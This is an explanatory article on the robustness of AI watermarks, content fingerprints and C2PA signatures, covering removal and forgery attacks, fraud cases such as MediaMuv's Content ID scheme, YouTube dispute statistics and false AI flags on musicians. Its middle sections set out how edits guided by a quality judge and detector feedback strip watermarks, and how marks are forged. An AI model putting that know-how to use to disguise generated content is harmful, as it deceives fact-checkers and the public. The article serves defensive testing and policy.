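The argument fails if there is only one good answer, as with some mathematics problems, because edits can't produce another. But such an answer can't carry a watermark either, since watermarking also requires a choice of good answers. The judge doesn't have to be able to write a good essay. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) point out in *Watermarking in the Sand* that it can be the watermarked model itself, because a "yes" or "no" is too short to carry a useful mark. They expect attacks to become easier as models improve, since better models make better judges.

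Zhang and colleagues tried this on three text watermarks. The average detection scores fell from between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above chance to between 0.7 and 1.6, the highest just under a threshold that allows 5% false positives. GPT-4 compared the quality of the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 to 1. Its average scores, between −0.07 and −0.09, slightly favored the originals, but they cover only the attacks that succeeded. Edelman and colleagues call the implementation a proof of concept that works neither perfectly nor very efficiently.

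### How long it takes and what it does to the text

The theorem doesn't say how many edits are enough. Mathematicians call the number of steps until the starting point no longer matters the mixing time. It is at most a constant times

(1/(1 − *g*)) × log(1/(*πε*)).

Here *ε* is the acceptable amount of remaining influence from the starting point, and *π* is the long-run probability of the least likely version. The number *g* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how slowly that influence fades. If *g* rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the first factor rises from 10 to 1,000. Nobody can calculate *g* for real essays, because there are far too many possible versions.

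Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) therefore tested the assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. They had a language model write 270 texts using three watermarks, and applied up to 1,000 successive edits to each. They then asked the same model which of two starting texts each edited version came from, and passed the hardest cases to stronger models. The final answers were right in all 4,555 tests, so the edits had clearly not removed every trace of the starting texts.

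However, an essay can lose its watermark long before it stops being recognisable as the same essay. In the researchers' own removal tests, some kinds of editing removed a mark from most of the texts. The table shows the kind of editing that worked best against each watermark once human reviewers had rejected the damaged texts.

| Watermark | Most successful editing | Mark gone | Mark gone and text as good as before |
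|---|---|---|---|
| SIR, which adapts to the meaning of the text | One sentence at a time | 75% | 49% |
| Green list | A few words at a time | 32% | 23% |
| Adaptive, which marks only the freer word choices | The whole document | 45% | 18% |
| Average of all 21 combinations of watermark and editing | | 26% | 10% |

Harel-Canada and colleagues emphasise the averages of 26% and 10%, but a determined attacker would not choose a method at random, so the more relevant figure for SIR is 49%. The quality ratings come from ten volunteers, who reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination, so all the figures in the last column are rough.

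The automatic judges were an obstacle for the attackers. The best one scored 77% on a combined measure of accuracy, and its errors accumulated over hundreds of edits. Those judges were models from 2024 or early 2025, though, and the researchers acknowledged that better ones could make the attacks practical. Speed was another obstacle. The slowest kind of edit took 213 seconds, so 100 of them would take about six hours, which is enough time for many students to write the essay themselves.

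Zhang and colleagues accept that a watermark can still be useful if it makes cheating or misinformation harder, or keeps AI-generated text out of training data. Zhao and colleagues add that most users probably won't try to remove a watermark. Snopes could still find the watermark in the fake picture of Senator McConnell, so its maker apparently either didn't try to remove it or failed.

### A deceiver has more choices than a pirate

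The impossibility argument applies much less to pirates. Someone who uploads a Stevie Wonder song needs it to stay recognizable as that song, so every acceptable version sounds like the reference file, and a good enough fingerprint could in principle match them all. Someone who wants people to believe that a senator is dying can use any convincing picture, and most convincing pictures don't carry a particular company's watermark.

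The deceiver can also start with an unmarked picture. The theorem assumes that the attacker has no unmarked model as good as the marked one. As Harel-Canada and colleagues note, an attacker who had one could use it to generate a new answer. People can download image models and run them without a watermark. This takes some skill or suitable hardware, and the pictures may be worse, but they only have to fool people who glance at them on a phone.

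This limits the value of a stronger mark. Suppose, for example, that people make 1,000 deceptive pictures. They make 300 with models that add no mark, try to remove the mark from 100, and leave it intact on the other 600. The detector catches 99% of intact marks.

| Situation | Pictures detected |
|---|---|
| Removal works 90% of the time | 604 |
| A stronger watermark cuts this to 10% | 683 |
| The 100 people who tried removal switch to unmarked models instead | 594 |

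The stronger watermark catches 79 more pictures than the weak one if nobody changes their behaviour. If the people it would have caught switch to unmarked models, it catches ten fewer. Nearly all the detections in every row come from the 600 pictures that nobody tried to disguise. That is a good reason to use watermarks, but also a reason not to give up much for the last few points of resistance to removal.

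Attackers also face more risk when they test edits on Content ID than on a public watermark detector. To test Content ID, they have to upload each attempt to YouTube, which then has a copy linked to an account. A claim usually doesn't affect the channel, and Bechtold and colleagues were able to upload several thousand private test videos. But if an owner finds a public copy and requests its removal, the uploader can get a strike. Attackers can use a public watermark detector without any such penalty, and its results show them when they can stop editing.

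Even a few answers from the detector help someone trying to escape it. If each edited version has a 10% chance of escaping and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is about 52% after seven attempts and about 90% after 22. Real attempts on the same picture won't be fully independent, but feedback also helped in experiments. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that the average removal rate before quality review rose from 26% to 36% if the attacker could stop when the detector's score was lowest. Some of the attacks by Müller and colleagues queried the detector about 30 times per picture.

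Google's public portal requires an account, has daily limits and gives no detailed score, all of which slow an attacker down. But a daily limit can hinder a fact-checker more than an attacker, because a fact-checker may need to check 50 different pictures in a day while an attacker may need to check only 20 versions of one. Limiting repeated checks of similar pictures would hinder the attacker more and the fact-checker less, provided the operator can recognise the edited versions and stop people from opening more accounts. An operator should also watch for long series of near-copies from accounts that have unlimited access under the EU's Code.

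### Planning an adaptive test

An adaptive test lets attackers learn from their failures, as real ones would. A company that runs an image generator could begin by describing two or three attackers it is worried about, such as a teenager with a free app, a skilled programmer who has read the published research, or a former employee who knows the watermark's settings. For each one, it should write down what the attacker knows, how much time and money they have, and how often they can test an image with the detector.

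Testers should also decide beforehand what counts as success. It's better to have reviewers judge whether an edited picture would still serve its purpose than to measure how close it is to the original, though that is easy to do. Reviewers shouldn't know which version is the original. They can also judge whether an edited essay would get the same grade, or whether an edited voice recording still sounds like the same person.

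Testers must count the files that meet all the conditions for a successful edit at once, such as losing the mark and staying usable. If a method removes the mark from half the pictures and ruins exactly those, multiplying the two success rates gives 25%, but the real figure is zero. Testers must also keep the detection threshold fixed during the count and report its false positive rate with the result.

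Attackers should first practise on one set of files and try several kinds of edit, including regeneration by a different model. The defenders can then improve the detector and let the attackers try again. The final test should use new files that neither side has seen, and the company should report the success rate of the most successful attack as well as the average. If an attack fails in all 150 attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 2%.

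A useful result might read like this invented one:

In November 2026, two testers who knew the watermarking method but not its key had five days and ten detector checks per picture. Their best method removed the watermark from 34 of 150 new pictures without making them less convincing to reviewers. The detector's false positive rate was 0.1%.

The 34 pictures are 23% of the total, and given the sample size, the true rate is probably between about 17% and 30%. A buyer can compare these conditions with its own, which it can't do with a phrase such as "tamper-resistant".

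A statement of a detector's accuracy should include the date, because a new attack can make the figure obsolete. With the same Gaussian Shading watermark, the detector read 93% of the message bits correctly against a guided regeneration method published in 2025, but 36% against a method published in 2026.

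## Preventing false claims and forged marks

Some people try to create false matches, which can earn them money from a stranger's song or make a real photograph look AI-generated. A detector that is hard to evade by editing a file isn't necessarily hard to fool in this way.

### 50,000 songs that belonged to other people

In 2016 Webster Batista Fernandez found recordings that nobody was earning money from, uploaded them to YouTube, claimed to own them and began to receive royalties. Early the next year, he and a partner, Jose Teran, set up a company, MediaMuv, to do this on a large scale. They eventually received $23,464,450.35, as Batista admitted in a *Plea Agreement* (2022) with the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona.

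MediaMuv needed access to YouTube's rights-management system. In February 2017 Batista emailed YouTube from a Hotmail address, signed another person's name, and claimed that MediaMuv owned over 50,000 songs. In July the pair invented three contracts with companies that supposedly managed artists, and sent them to YouTube and to an intermediary that helped administer the songs. They also wrote emails in the names of employees who didn't exist. All this evidence came from MediaMuv, and a phone call to one of the artists might have ended the scheme.

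It is unclear how much of the checking was YouTube's job. According to the plea agreement, MediaMuv had contracts with both YouTube and the intermediary. But TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* reports that MediaMuv was never a direct member of Content ID and worked through a trusted company that was. If so, YouTube's protection against false claims depended on that company's checks.

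MediaMuv's choice of songs also helped it avoid detection. It paid more than five people to search YouTube for Latin music that nobody had monetised, then registered the recordings, some under invented label names. Content ID can flag a conflict when two partners claim the same work, but probably no other partner had claimed these songs. Because the proceeds averaged about $470 a song, many artists would have had little to notice.

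The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023), called this one of the largest music-royalty frauds ever and announced a 70-month prison sentence for Teran. Batista got 46 months. Hundreds of artists came forward, and the court ordered the two men to pay $3.3 million in restitution, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*. The restitution is about 14% of what they took.

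### Extortion by takedown notice

A person can make a false claim without using Content ID or having a match. In January 2019, Christopher Brady sent YouTube removal requests for videos by two Minecraft players known as Kenzo and ObbyRaidz. Brady claimed to have made the videos and linked to other copies as proof. YouTube removed the videos and gave both channels strikes. ObbyRaidz then received a message demanding $150 by PayPal or $75 in bitcoin and threatening a third strike, which usually closes an account. YouTube's *Complaint for Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2019) traces at least fifteen online identities to Brady. YouTube learned of the scheme only after the two players made it public.

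Contesting a notice created another danger, because an uploader who wants a video restored has to give a name, address and phone number, which YouTube forwards to the complainant. A third player, Cxlvxn, submitted these details in July 2019 and six days later reported a "swatting", a hoax emergency call meant to send armed police to someone's home. YouTube alleged that Brady appeared to have used the address for the swatting. Brady settled the lawsuit for $25,000, agreed to an injunction against further false notices, and apologised publicly for sending dozens, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Settles Lawsuit With Alleged DMCA Extortion Scammer for $25,000*.

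Victims of false notices have seldom won in American courts, although Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* (2024) lists several rulings in their favour. One was against a YouTube user who had posed as an employee of the games company Bungie and sent 96 unauthorised notices.

AI has made false notices easier to produce. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes monitoring companies that send AI-generated notices in bulk to WordPress.com, which Automattic owns. One company sent large numbers of notices about content that didn't exist. Software can reject those by checking whether the reported page exists, but Brady's notices would have passed that test.

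### Who gets the stronger tools

YouTube's figures for the second half of 2023 show how abuse varied with access to its removal tools:

| Removal tool | Who could use it | Requests that reviewers judged abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Public webform | Anyone with an account | 6.17% |
| Copyright Match Tool | Over 3 million channels | 0.96% |
| Enterprise Webform | Some large rights holders and anti-piracy companies | 0.00% |

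According to YouTube, the webform's abuse rate was more than ten times higher than the rate across its other removal tools, as it was again in 2025. It was about six times higher than the rate for the Copyright Match Tool alone. In the first half of 2022, when just over 2 million channels had the Copyright Match Tool, YouTube put the abuse rate in the restricted tools at 0.3% or lower. Two periods are too few to prove that wider access caused the increase, but they fit YouTube's argument that wider access brings more abuse.

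These rates include only the attempts that reviewers recognised and rejected. YouTube removed the videos in Brady's first notices, so those notices would have been counted as successful removals. The figures also leave out Content ID claims. Restricting access probably reduces the number of abusers, but an abuser who gets access can do much more damage, as MediaMuv did.

The restriction also excludes small rights holders, which was one cause of the missed works in the audit by Bechtold and colleagues. It may also have helped MediaMuv, which looked for songs that nobody had claimed. One compromise would be to let any musician register a recording solely to stop others from claiming it, without the power to block or monetise videos. A false registration could then delay a real owner's claims, but it couldn't take money from thousands of uploaders.

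### A real photograph with an AI watermark

With AI watermarks, a forger may want to damage somebody's credibility. For example, someone who wants to discredit a real photograph of a police officer hitting a protester could add a generator's watermark to a copy and post it online. Reporters who check the copy with a public detector would wrongly conclude that AI probably made or edited it, and people may start to doubt the original too.

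A forged mark can also lead people to blame the wrong company. If someone makes an abusive picture with a model on a home computer and adds OpenAI's mark, OpenAI will get the complaints, and investigators may waste weeks looking for an OpenAI customer.

A trivial retouch with an AI tool can put a genuine watermark on a real photograph, so an attacker may not have to forge one. Similarly, if a generator stores fingerprints of its output, a customer can get somebody else's photograph into the database by having the tool return it almost unchanged. This is the closest AI equivalent of MediaMuv's scheme, but the customer doesn't have to apply for access.

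Some people may want a false mark on their own work. AI companies can use watermarks to keep synthetic pictures out of their training data, so a photographer could add the same kind of mark to real photographs to keep them out too. Müller and colleagues call this "watermark mimicry". A newspaper that later checks those photographs may conclude that they are synthetic.

### What a forger needs

How hard a watermark is to forge depends on the watermark and on what the forger has. Zhu and colleagues forged several diffusion-model watermarks using one marked picture and a substitute image model, without access to the original generator. The detector scored the forgeries above unmarked pictures nearly every time.

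Müller and colleagues got different results with three watermarks for generators that build pictures from tokens. Forgery failed unless the attacker had the exact network that the detector used to turn a picture back into tokens, and even a closely related network wasn't enough.

BitMark had resisted removal by outsiders, but it was easier to forge. The researchers tested 100 forgeries on the detector and found three settings that worked well. They could then forge the mark on any number of photographs without using the detector again. In one example, the forgery barely changed how the photograph looked, but the probability that an unmarked picture would score as high as the photograph did fell from 2% to one in 10¹⁹.

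*Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-Based Semantic Deflection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares forgery and removal directly. The table shows how often the detector was right, meaning that it rejected a forged picture or still recognised a marked one after someone tried to remove the mark.

| Watermark | After forgery, all methods tried | After forgery, the one method tried on all four | After removal |
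|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 99.92% | 99.92% | 43.95% |
| Tree-Ring | 89.20% | 89.24% | 53.03% |
| Gaussian Shading | 15.77% | 28.56% | 99.93% |
| PAI | 96.33% | 92.00% | 99.00% |

Stable Signature resisted forgery but not removal, and Gaussian Shading did the reverse. The researchers tried only one of their three forgery methods on Stable Signature, but the contrast remains when the two are compared on that method alone. The researchers designed PAI, which gives them an interest in the outcome. Stable Signature's removal figure averages two very different results, 0.28% and 87.62%. Zhu and colleagues found that one removal attack defeated Gaussian Shading almost completely, so its 99.93% figure may not hold for other attacks or settings.

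### Why a robust mark can be easier to forge

A detector that accepts watermarks damaged by editing also accepts imperfect forgeries. The 64-bit watermark that Cao and colleagues designed counts as a match if at least 46 bits are correct. An unrelated picture gets about 32 right by chance, so a forger has to correct only about 14 more. Requiring 60 correct bits would raise that to about 28, but a genuine mark could then lose only four bits to editing, instead of 18, and still match.

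Liu and colleagues argue that one score can't solve this problem, because removing a mark lowers the score and forging one raises it. PAI measures the direction of the change as well as its size, and they found that the two attacks moved pictures in different directions. However, PAI gives each user a private key, so the checker has to know which key to try. This makes PAI more suitable for an artist who wants to prove authorship than for a newspaper with a picture of unknown origin.

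Some robust marks don't depend on what the picture shows. Such a mark can survive a lot of repainting, but a forger can also easily copy it from a picture of a dog to a picture of a courtroom.

Zhu and colleagues counter this by tying the mark to what the picture shows. Their software first generates an unmarked picture and summarises its content with a neural network. It then generates the picture again with the mark added, using the summary to choose where in the noise pattern and at which step of generation to add it. To check a suspect picture, the detector summarises that picture and looks for the mark in the corresponding place. If someone has copied the mark from a picture of a dog to one of a courtroom, the detector will probably look in the wrong place and reject the copied mark.

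The method's main drawback is that the company has to generate every picture twice. An edit that changes a picture's meaning could also make the detector miss a genuine mark. The method sorts pictures into a limited number of groups, so a forger who has a marked picture of a similar scene may still get the right settings. The attackers in the researchers' tests didn't know how the method worked, and one who did might do better.

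### Pictures designed to collide

Apple faced forged fingerprints in August 2021. It had announced that iPhones would use a neural fingerprint called NeuralHash to compare photographs bound for iCloud storage with a list of known child abuse images. A developer extracted a version of the network from Apple's software and published it. Within about a day, someone had made a meaningless grey image with the same hash as a photograph of a dog.

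A collision is two different files with the same hash. Accidental collisions can be extremely rare, but that doesn't protect against pictures designed to collide. When a neural network computes the hash, anyone who has the network can calculate which changes to a picture bring its hash closer to the one they want.

Apple replied that the published version wasn't the final one and that the plan didn't rely on a single hash. An account would need about 30 matches before Apple could examine any of them. Apple's servers would then check the images using a second, independent hash. Attackers couldn't test images on this hash because Apple kept it secret. Finally, a person would review the images before Apple reported anyone. Apple postponed the system after wider criticism over privacy and surveillance and abandoned it in 2022, so nobody knows how well these safeguards would have worked.

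### The camera that signed a flying pug

A forger can also obtain a genuine signature for a false picture. On 27 August 2025 Nikon (2025) announced new Z6III camera software, which included a service for signing photographs with C2PA records. Eight days later Nikon confirmed a fault. The photographer Adam Horshack had got the Z6III to sign a picture taken with an uncertified camera, and later an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

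Nikon suspended the service and then revoked every certificate issued for it. It told photographers that the records on their pictures were no longer valid proof of origin. Honest users therefore also lost the evidence for their real photographs.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains why the revocation didn't immediately solve the problem. A camera that already had a certificate could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service. The available checking tools also didn't look for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the pug picture. When Horshack forced a tool to check for revocation, it rejected the picture. Golaszewski and colleagues later found the same weakness in some certified checkers.

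The problem extends beyond Nikon. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that even a phone camera app with the standard's highest security rating could sign an AI image as a photograph.

### Who should be able to run the detector

Anyone can check a C2PA signature without being able to create one. Most watermarks don't separate checking from creating in this way. People need a watermark's detector to measure its errors, but they can also use it to practise forgeries.

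| Who can run the detector | What a forger can learn from it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the company | Nothing, although a forger may still copy a mark from a published file | Nothing, so they have to take the company's word |
| Anyone, through a website | Whether each attempt succeeds | Results for their own files, within the website's limits |
| Anyone, on their own computer | Whether each attempt succeeds, and often how close it came, with unlimited tries | Error rates on any collection of files |

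Keeping the detector private also gives forgers less to gain. If only Google can read a mark, a forged mark won't discredit a photograph until Google announces that it found one. But the public then has to trust Google, which may not want to admit that its tool made a harmful picture or that its detector was wrong. Outsiders can find a public detector's errors, as Full Fact apparently did with the politicians' images.

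A reasonable compromise is a public website that limits repeated checks of similar files, plus a second, secret test for disputed results. A forger who passed the public test would still have to pass the secret one, which they couldn't practise on. The two-key text watermark by Sander and colleagues works roughly like this. Independent testers could get full access under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rates.

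### Five controls, in order

**Platforms should vet the people who may register works or sign files.** A platform should confirm ownership with somebody the applicant didn't nominate, such as an artist it contacts through an official website. It can also cap the number of works a new partner registers and withhold the partner's first few months of revenue. Vetting signers can put their privacy at risk. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A filmmaker gives her name, email address and country when she installs C2PA-enabled software, and later wants to send footage to reporters anonymously. Companies should therefore store verified identities separately rather than write them into every file.

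**Every reference file and key should be logged.** For each reference file, the log should include who registered it, what evidence they gave, and which claims followed. For each watermark or signing key, it should include the dates of use, the products that used it, and everyone who had access. A provider that changes its watermark key every month has to distrust only one month's files if a key leaks. However, its detector has to try more keys on each file, which raises the false positive rate.

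**Testers should measure forgery separately from removal.** The usual false positive rate doesn't include forgeries. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector would accidentally flag about 100 out of 100,000 real news photographs. If people tried to forge marks on 500 of them and succeeded 71% of the time, the rate for Gaussian Shading in the shared test, the detector would wrongly flag about 355 more. Those would probably include the most important pictures, because forgers choose their targets. Testers should start with real photographs and try to forge marks with no marked examples, with one, with many, and with access to the detector. They should report how many forgeries succeeded at each level of access and still looked like the original photographs.

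**An accusation should require a second kind of evidence, one the attacker couldn't have obtained in the same way as the first.** A watermark and a signed record from the same editing tool don't count as two, because one trivial retouch can produce both. Better evidence would be the original camera file, other people's photographs of the event, or the generator's log of what the customer submitted. An earlier unmarked copy also helps if an independent archive confirms its date, but not if the accuser supplies the date, since Brady also linked to copies as "proof". Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* offers a depth check, which can confirm that a camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a picture on a screen. The check may not help if someone bypasses the lens and feeds the camera false data.

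**Platforms and camera makers should plan for revocation before they need it.** When YouTube removes a bad reference file, it also releases every claim that came from it. An AI label needs the same link to the key or fingerprint behind it, so the platform can withdraw the label later. Checking tools should look for revoked certificates by default and explain the result, since a revoked certificate doesn't prove a picture is fake. If a signing key leaks on a known date, checkers can still accept records with a trusted timestamp from before the leak. Nikon couldn't separate good records from bad ones by date because the fault had been there since launch. A company in that position has to tell honest photographers quickly, so they can keep their original files and find other proof.

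## Handling disputes over a match

When an uploader disputes a Content ID claim, the company that made the claim decides whether to keep it, unless the case reaches a court. YouTube sets deadlines and checks paperwork but doesn't judge who is right, and the outcome often depends on which side stops answering first.

### From claim to court

Suppose a guitar teacher posts a lesson that contains ten seconds of a hit song, and a record label claims the video and takes the advertising money. The teacher can do nothing, cut out the song, or dispute the claim. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* lists the valid reasons for a dispute, such as a licence, a copyright exception or a mistaken match.

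| Step | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | The label | 30 days | The claim lapses |
| Appeal | The label | 7 days | The claim lapses |
| Takedown request | YouTube, which checks that the request is valid | None, or 7 days if the label chooses to give warning | The video comes down and the channel gets a strike |
| Counter notification | A court, if the label sues | 10 US working days for the label to show that it has started legal action | YouTube restores the video |

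YouTube says the label answers both the dispute and the appeal because YouTube doesn't know who has licensed what and can't determine what counts as fair use. The appeal puts more pressure on the label because it can no longer simply reinstate its claim. It has to release the claim, let it lapse or file a takedown request, which is a legal step. If the claim blocks the video, YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* says the teacher may be able to skip the dispute and start with the appeal. That cuts the longest wait for the label's answers from 37 days to seven, but a strike could also come sooner.

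This arrangement works badly when the claimant is dishonest, because the person who made the false claim also reviews the dispute. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) reports that somebody used a distributor's Content ID access to claim the folk singer Murphy Campbell's own videos.

The video can keep earning money during a dispute, and YouTube holds that money separately and pays it to whoever wins. According to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, if the teacher disputes within five days of the claim, YouTube holds everything the video has earned since the claim. After that, YouTube holds only what the video earns from the day of the dispute, and the label keeps the rest. Many videos presumably earn most of their money early, so a teacher who spends a week looking for a lawyer could win the dispute and still lose most of the income.

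The label can file a takedown request at any point, which can lead to a strike against the teacher's channel. Three strikes within 90 days can end the channel. If the label gives seven days' warning, the teacher can avoid the strike by cancelling the appeal, but the claim stays in place.

To contest a takedown, the teacher has to send a counter notification, a legal request that gives the claimant the teacher's name and address. According to YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification*, the teacher must also swear, under penalty of perjury, that they believe in good faith the removal was a mistake, and accept the authority of an American federal court. A lawyer can submit it instead, which keeps the teacher's home address private but costs money.

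YouTube rejects counter notifications that are incomplete or don't explain why the uploader is allowed to use the material. In late 2023 it forwarded 21% of counter notifications to claimants and rejected 76%.

### How far uploaders go

Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the 2.5 billion claims made in 2025, or 0.51%, according to TorrentFreak. They won 67.42% of those disputes and 75% of their appeals. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage at which the claimant had to go to court, and fewer than 1% of these, at most about a hundred, led to a lawsuit.

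YouTube published a more detailed breakdown for the second half of 2023, which shows where people stopped.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes that the uploader lost | 1,405,147 |
| Lost disputes that the uploader appealed | 84,665 |
| Appeals that skipped the dispute step | 94,343 |
| Appeals that the uploader lost | 81,833 |
| Lost appeals that ended in a takedown | 13,486 |
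| Counter notifications after those takedowns | 2,996 |

Of the uploaders who lost a dispute, 94% didn't appeal, although 54% of appeals succeeded. Those who appealed probably had stronger cases, so we can't assume that half of the others would have won. But if even a tenth of the 1.3 million who didn't appeal had done so and won, the number of successful appeals would have more than doubled.

The lost appeals didn't usually end in a takedown either, because in 84% of them the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video. Some may have realised they were wrong, while others may have had a good case but decided it was not worth risking a strike.

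### Why half a percent is not the error rate

YouTube says in its 2023 report that, although disputes are rare, its process "provides real recourse" for uploaders who believe they have the right to use the material. The high success rate of disputes gives this some support, but it doesn't show that undisputed claims are correct, because many uploaders may not dispute wrong claims.

Let *d* be the share of claims that uploaders dispute, *w* the share of disputes they win, and *r* the share of wrongly claimed uploaders who file a dispute. If uploaders win exactly those disputes in which the claim was wrong, the share of all claims that are wrong is

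*dw* / *r*.

For 2025, *dw* is 0.35%, or about 8.7 million successful disputes. Nobody knows *r*, and the answer varies enormously with it:

| Wrongly claimed uploaders who dispute | Share of all claims that are wrong | Number of wrong claims in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35% | 8.7 million |
| Half | 0.7% | 17 million |
| One in ten | 3.5% | 87 million |
| One in a hundred | 35% | 866 million |

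The table also assumes that uploaders win a dispute only when the claim was wrong, and lose only when it was right, which is too simple. YouTube counts a dispute as successful if the claimant doesn't answer within 30 days, and an understaffed label may let a valid claim lapse. If that explained a quarter of the wins, every percentage in the table would fall by a quarter. Some claimants also reject disputes that they should accept, and correcting for that would raise the percentages. Both effects are small compared with the uncertainty about how many people never dispute a wrong claim.

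Many people have harmless reasons for not disputing a claim. For example, someone whose holiday video earns nothing may never read the notice. These claims can still be wrong, so the dispute rate would be a poor measure of error even if nobody were afraid to dispute.

### Reasons to stay silent

There is good evidence that some creators are afraid to dispute claims. EFF interviewed several experienced video makers in 2020. Lindsay Ellis, a film critic with over a million subscribers, had left hundreds of claims unchallenged for years because she and her channel manager didn't know they could contest them. "We were scared to do it," the manager said. When they finally contested the claims, they found they could have been collecting the advertising money all along.

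Todd Nathanson, who reviews pop songs, chose to let the labels take the advertising money from all his videos. He can afford this because he lives on payments from fans, but a newcomer probably couldn't. Harry Brewis, another critic, spent a week and a half recutting one review until the software stopped finding matches, and paid a lawyer $1,000 to assess the clips. None of these decisions would count as a dispute in YouTube's statistics.

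EFF used these interviews to challenge YouTube's first transparency report, from 2021, in which YouTube took the low dispute rate as a sign that errors were rare. EFF is a campaigning organisation, and it spoke to only a few people, most of them critics whose work depends on clips. The interviews show that even well-informed creators leave wrong claims undisputed, but they can't be used to estimate *r*.

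Hallinan and colleagues found similar complaints in their larger sample of 135 videos. The appeal system was criticised in 46 videos, and 53 raised the possibility of losing a channel. Creators discussed appealing in 74 videos and going public in 68. The music teacher Rick Beato said in one video that "the only recourse is to go to Twitter". Going public works better for somebody with a large audience. These creators had chosen to complain in public, so they may be less timid than average.

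Content ID had blocked the panel on music lawsuits hosted by the Engelberg Center at New York University's law school. The center disputed the claims, but Universal Music rejected the dispute for several songs. Four claims remained on one video, and the lawyers couldn't find out whether losing an appeal would mean one strike or four. The law school could have lost its entire channel if it got three strikes.

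The center contacted YouTube through private channels, and some weeks later the claims disappeared. YouTube never answered the question, though it now states on its help pages that a video can have only one strike at a time. Most uploaders have no private contact at YouTube, and many would presumably have given up.

### Protecting lawful uploads before a filter blocks them

The European Union has tried to protect uploaders before they need to dispute a match. Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they make "best efforts" to prevent them, which in practice often requires filters. Poland asked the EU's highest court to annul the rule, arguing that filters would block lawful speech.

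The CJEU dismissed the case, *Poland v Parliament and Council*, in April 2022, but it limited what governments may require. It ruled out measures that filter and block lawful content at upload, and repeated that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it may not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content. Platforms also can't be required to block material if they would need an independent legal assessment to see that it was unlawful. Brieske and Peukert conclude in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?*, from the ruling and the official guidance, that a complaints procedure after blocking is not enough.

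Germany had already turned this idea into detailed rules, in force since August 2021. A platform must presume that an upload is lawful if it uses less than half of somebody else's work, combines it with other material, earns little or no money, and keeps the borrowed part short. The limits are 15 seconds of video or audio, 160 characters of text, or 125 kilobytes of an image. As an exception to the one-half rule, an upload may use a whole image within that size limit.

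The guitar teacher's ten seconds would therefore stay online if the lesson made no significant income. If it did, or if the excerpt were longer but still under half of the song, the teacher could flag the use as lawful during the upload. The label could complain, and the lesson would stay online while the platform decided, for which it would have a week. As an exception for valuable works such as new films, a trusted rights holder can have an upload blocked immediately if a person has reviewed it and declares that it would seriously harm sales.

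Brieske and Peukert checked whether eight platforms fulfilled six duties under the German law, using 514 documents, including terms of service and help pages, that they collected between July and November 2021. No platform clearly fulfilled all six. All eight had a complaints procedure and most had upload filters, but none clearly let users flag an upload as lawful. Several platforms added or expanded tools for rights holders during those months.

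The researchers read what the platforms published and didn't upload test files, so the platforms may have had protections they didn't advertise. The evidence is also five years old. But the researchers offer a convincing reason for the imbalance. Although the law gave uploaders rights, a platform that blocks lawful uploads faces few consequences, while one that fails to block infringing uploads may have to pay damages.

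The limits on excerpts have no equivalent for AI-generated media, since a fifteen-second AI-generated clip is no more lawful than a thirty-second one. The presumption is more useful, because a platform could likewise wait to act on an uncertain AI match until someone has reviewed it.

### Musicians who had to prove they were human

Independent musicians reach Spotify and Apple Music through distributors, companies that deliver songs to many services at once. Some distributors now screen songs for AI before release, so one false alarm can keep a song off every service.

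In April 2026 the distributor TuneCore questioned whether the American metal band Zao, a customer for over a decade, had used generative AI on its new record. The band published its recording sessions to clear its name, but at first it couldn't reach anyone who could explain the decision, according to 凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), a Chinese article about musicians suspected of using AI. Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026) describes a similar case from the autumn. TuneCore flagged a song by the dancehall veteran Papa Michigan, who responded with a post showing the studio and the musicians who had played on the song.

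Another distributor, Ditto Music, withdrew "I Need U" by the singer JKLN from Apple Music, TikTok and other services. JKLN says she wrote, produced, recorded and mixed the song herself. Wieduwilt reports in *Real artist's song flagged as AI and deleted from Apple Music* that Spotify kept it online.

These accounts rely largely on the musicians' own word, and they don't show how common such mistakes are. *The AI Purge Has Begun* (Gouveia, 2026) and *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) both argue that tools meant to protect human artists are now hurting them. Someone releasing a first single probably can't interest a reporter in their case the way a well-known band can.

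Distributors have an incentive to be strict. Universal Music sued the distributor DistroKid in September 2026 over allegedly infringing recordings and low-quality AI content. DistroKid disputes the allegations. A distributor may end up in court for letting an AI-generated song through, but may lose only one small customer by wrongly rejecting a song made by a person. Platforms under the German copyright law had much the same incentive to block too much.

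### Why an AI accusation is harder to answer

The guitar teacher can answer a copyright claim with a licence, but a musician accused of using AI has to prove that they didn't use it. Ditto Music's *My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?* asks for social media accounts with a long history, footage of live performances, interviews or press coverage, and evidence of the production process, such as project files.

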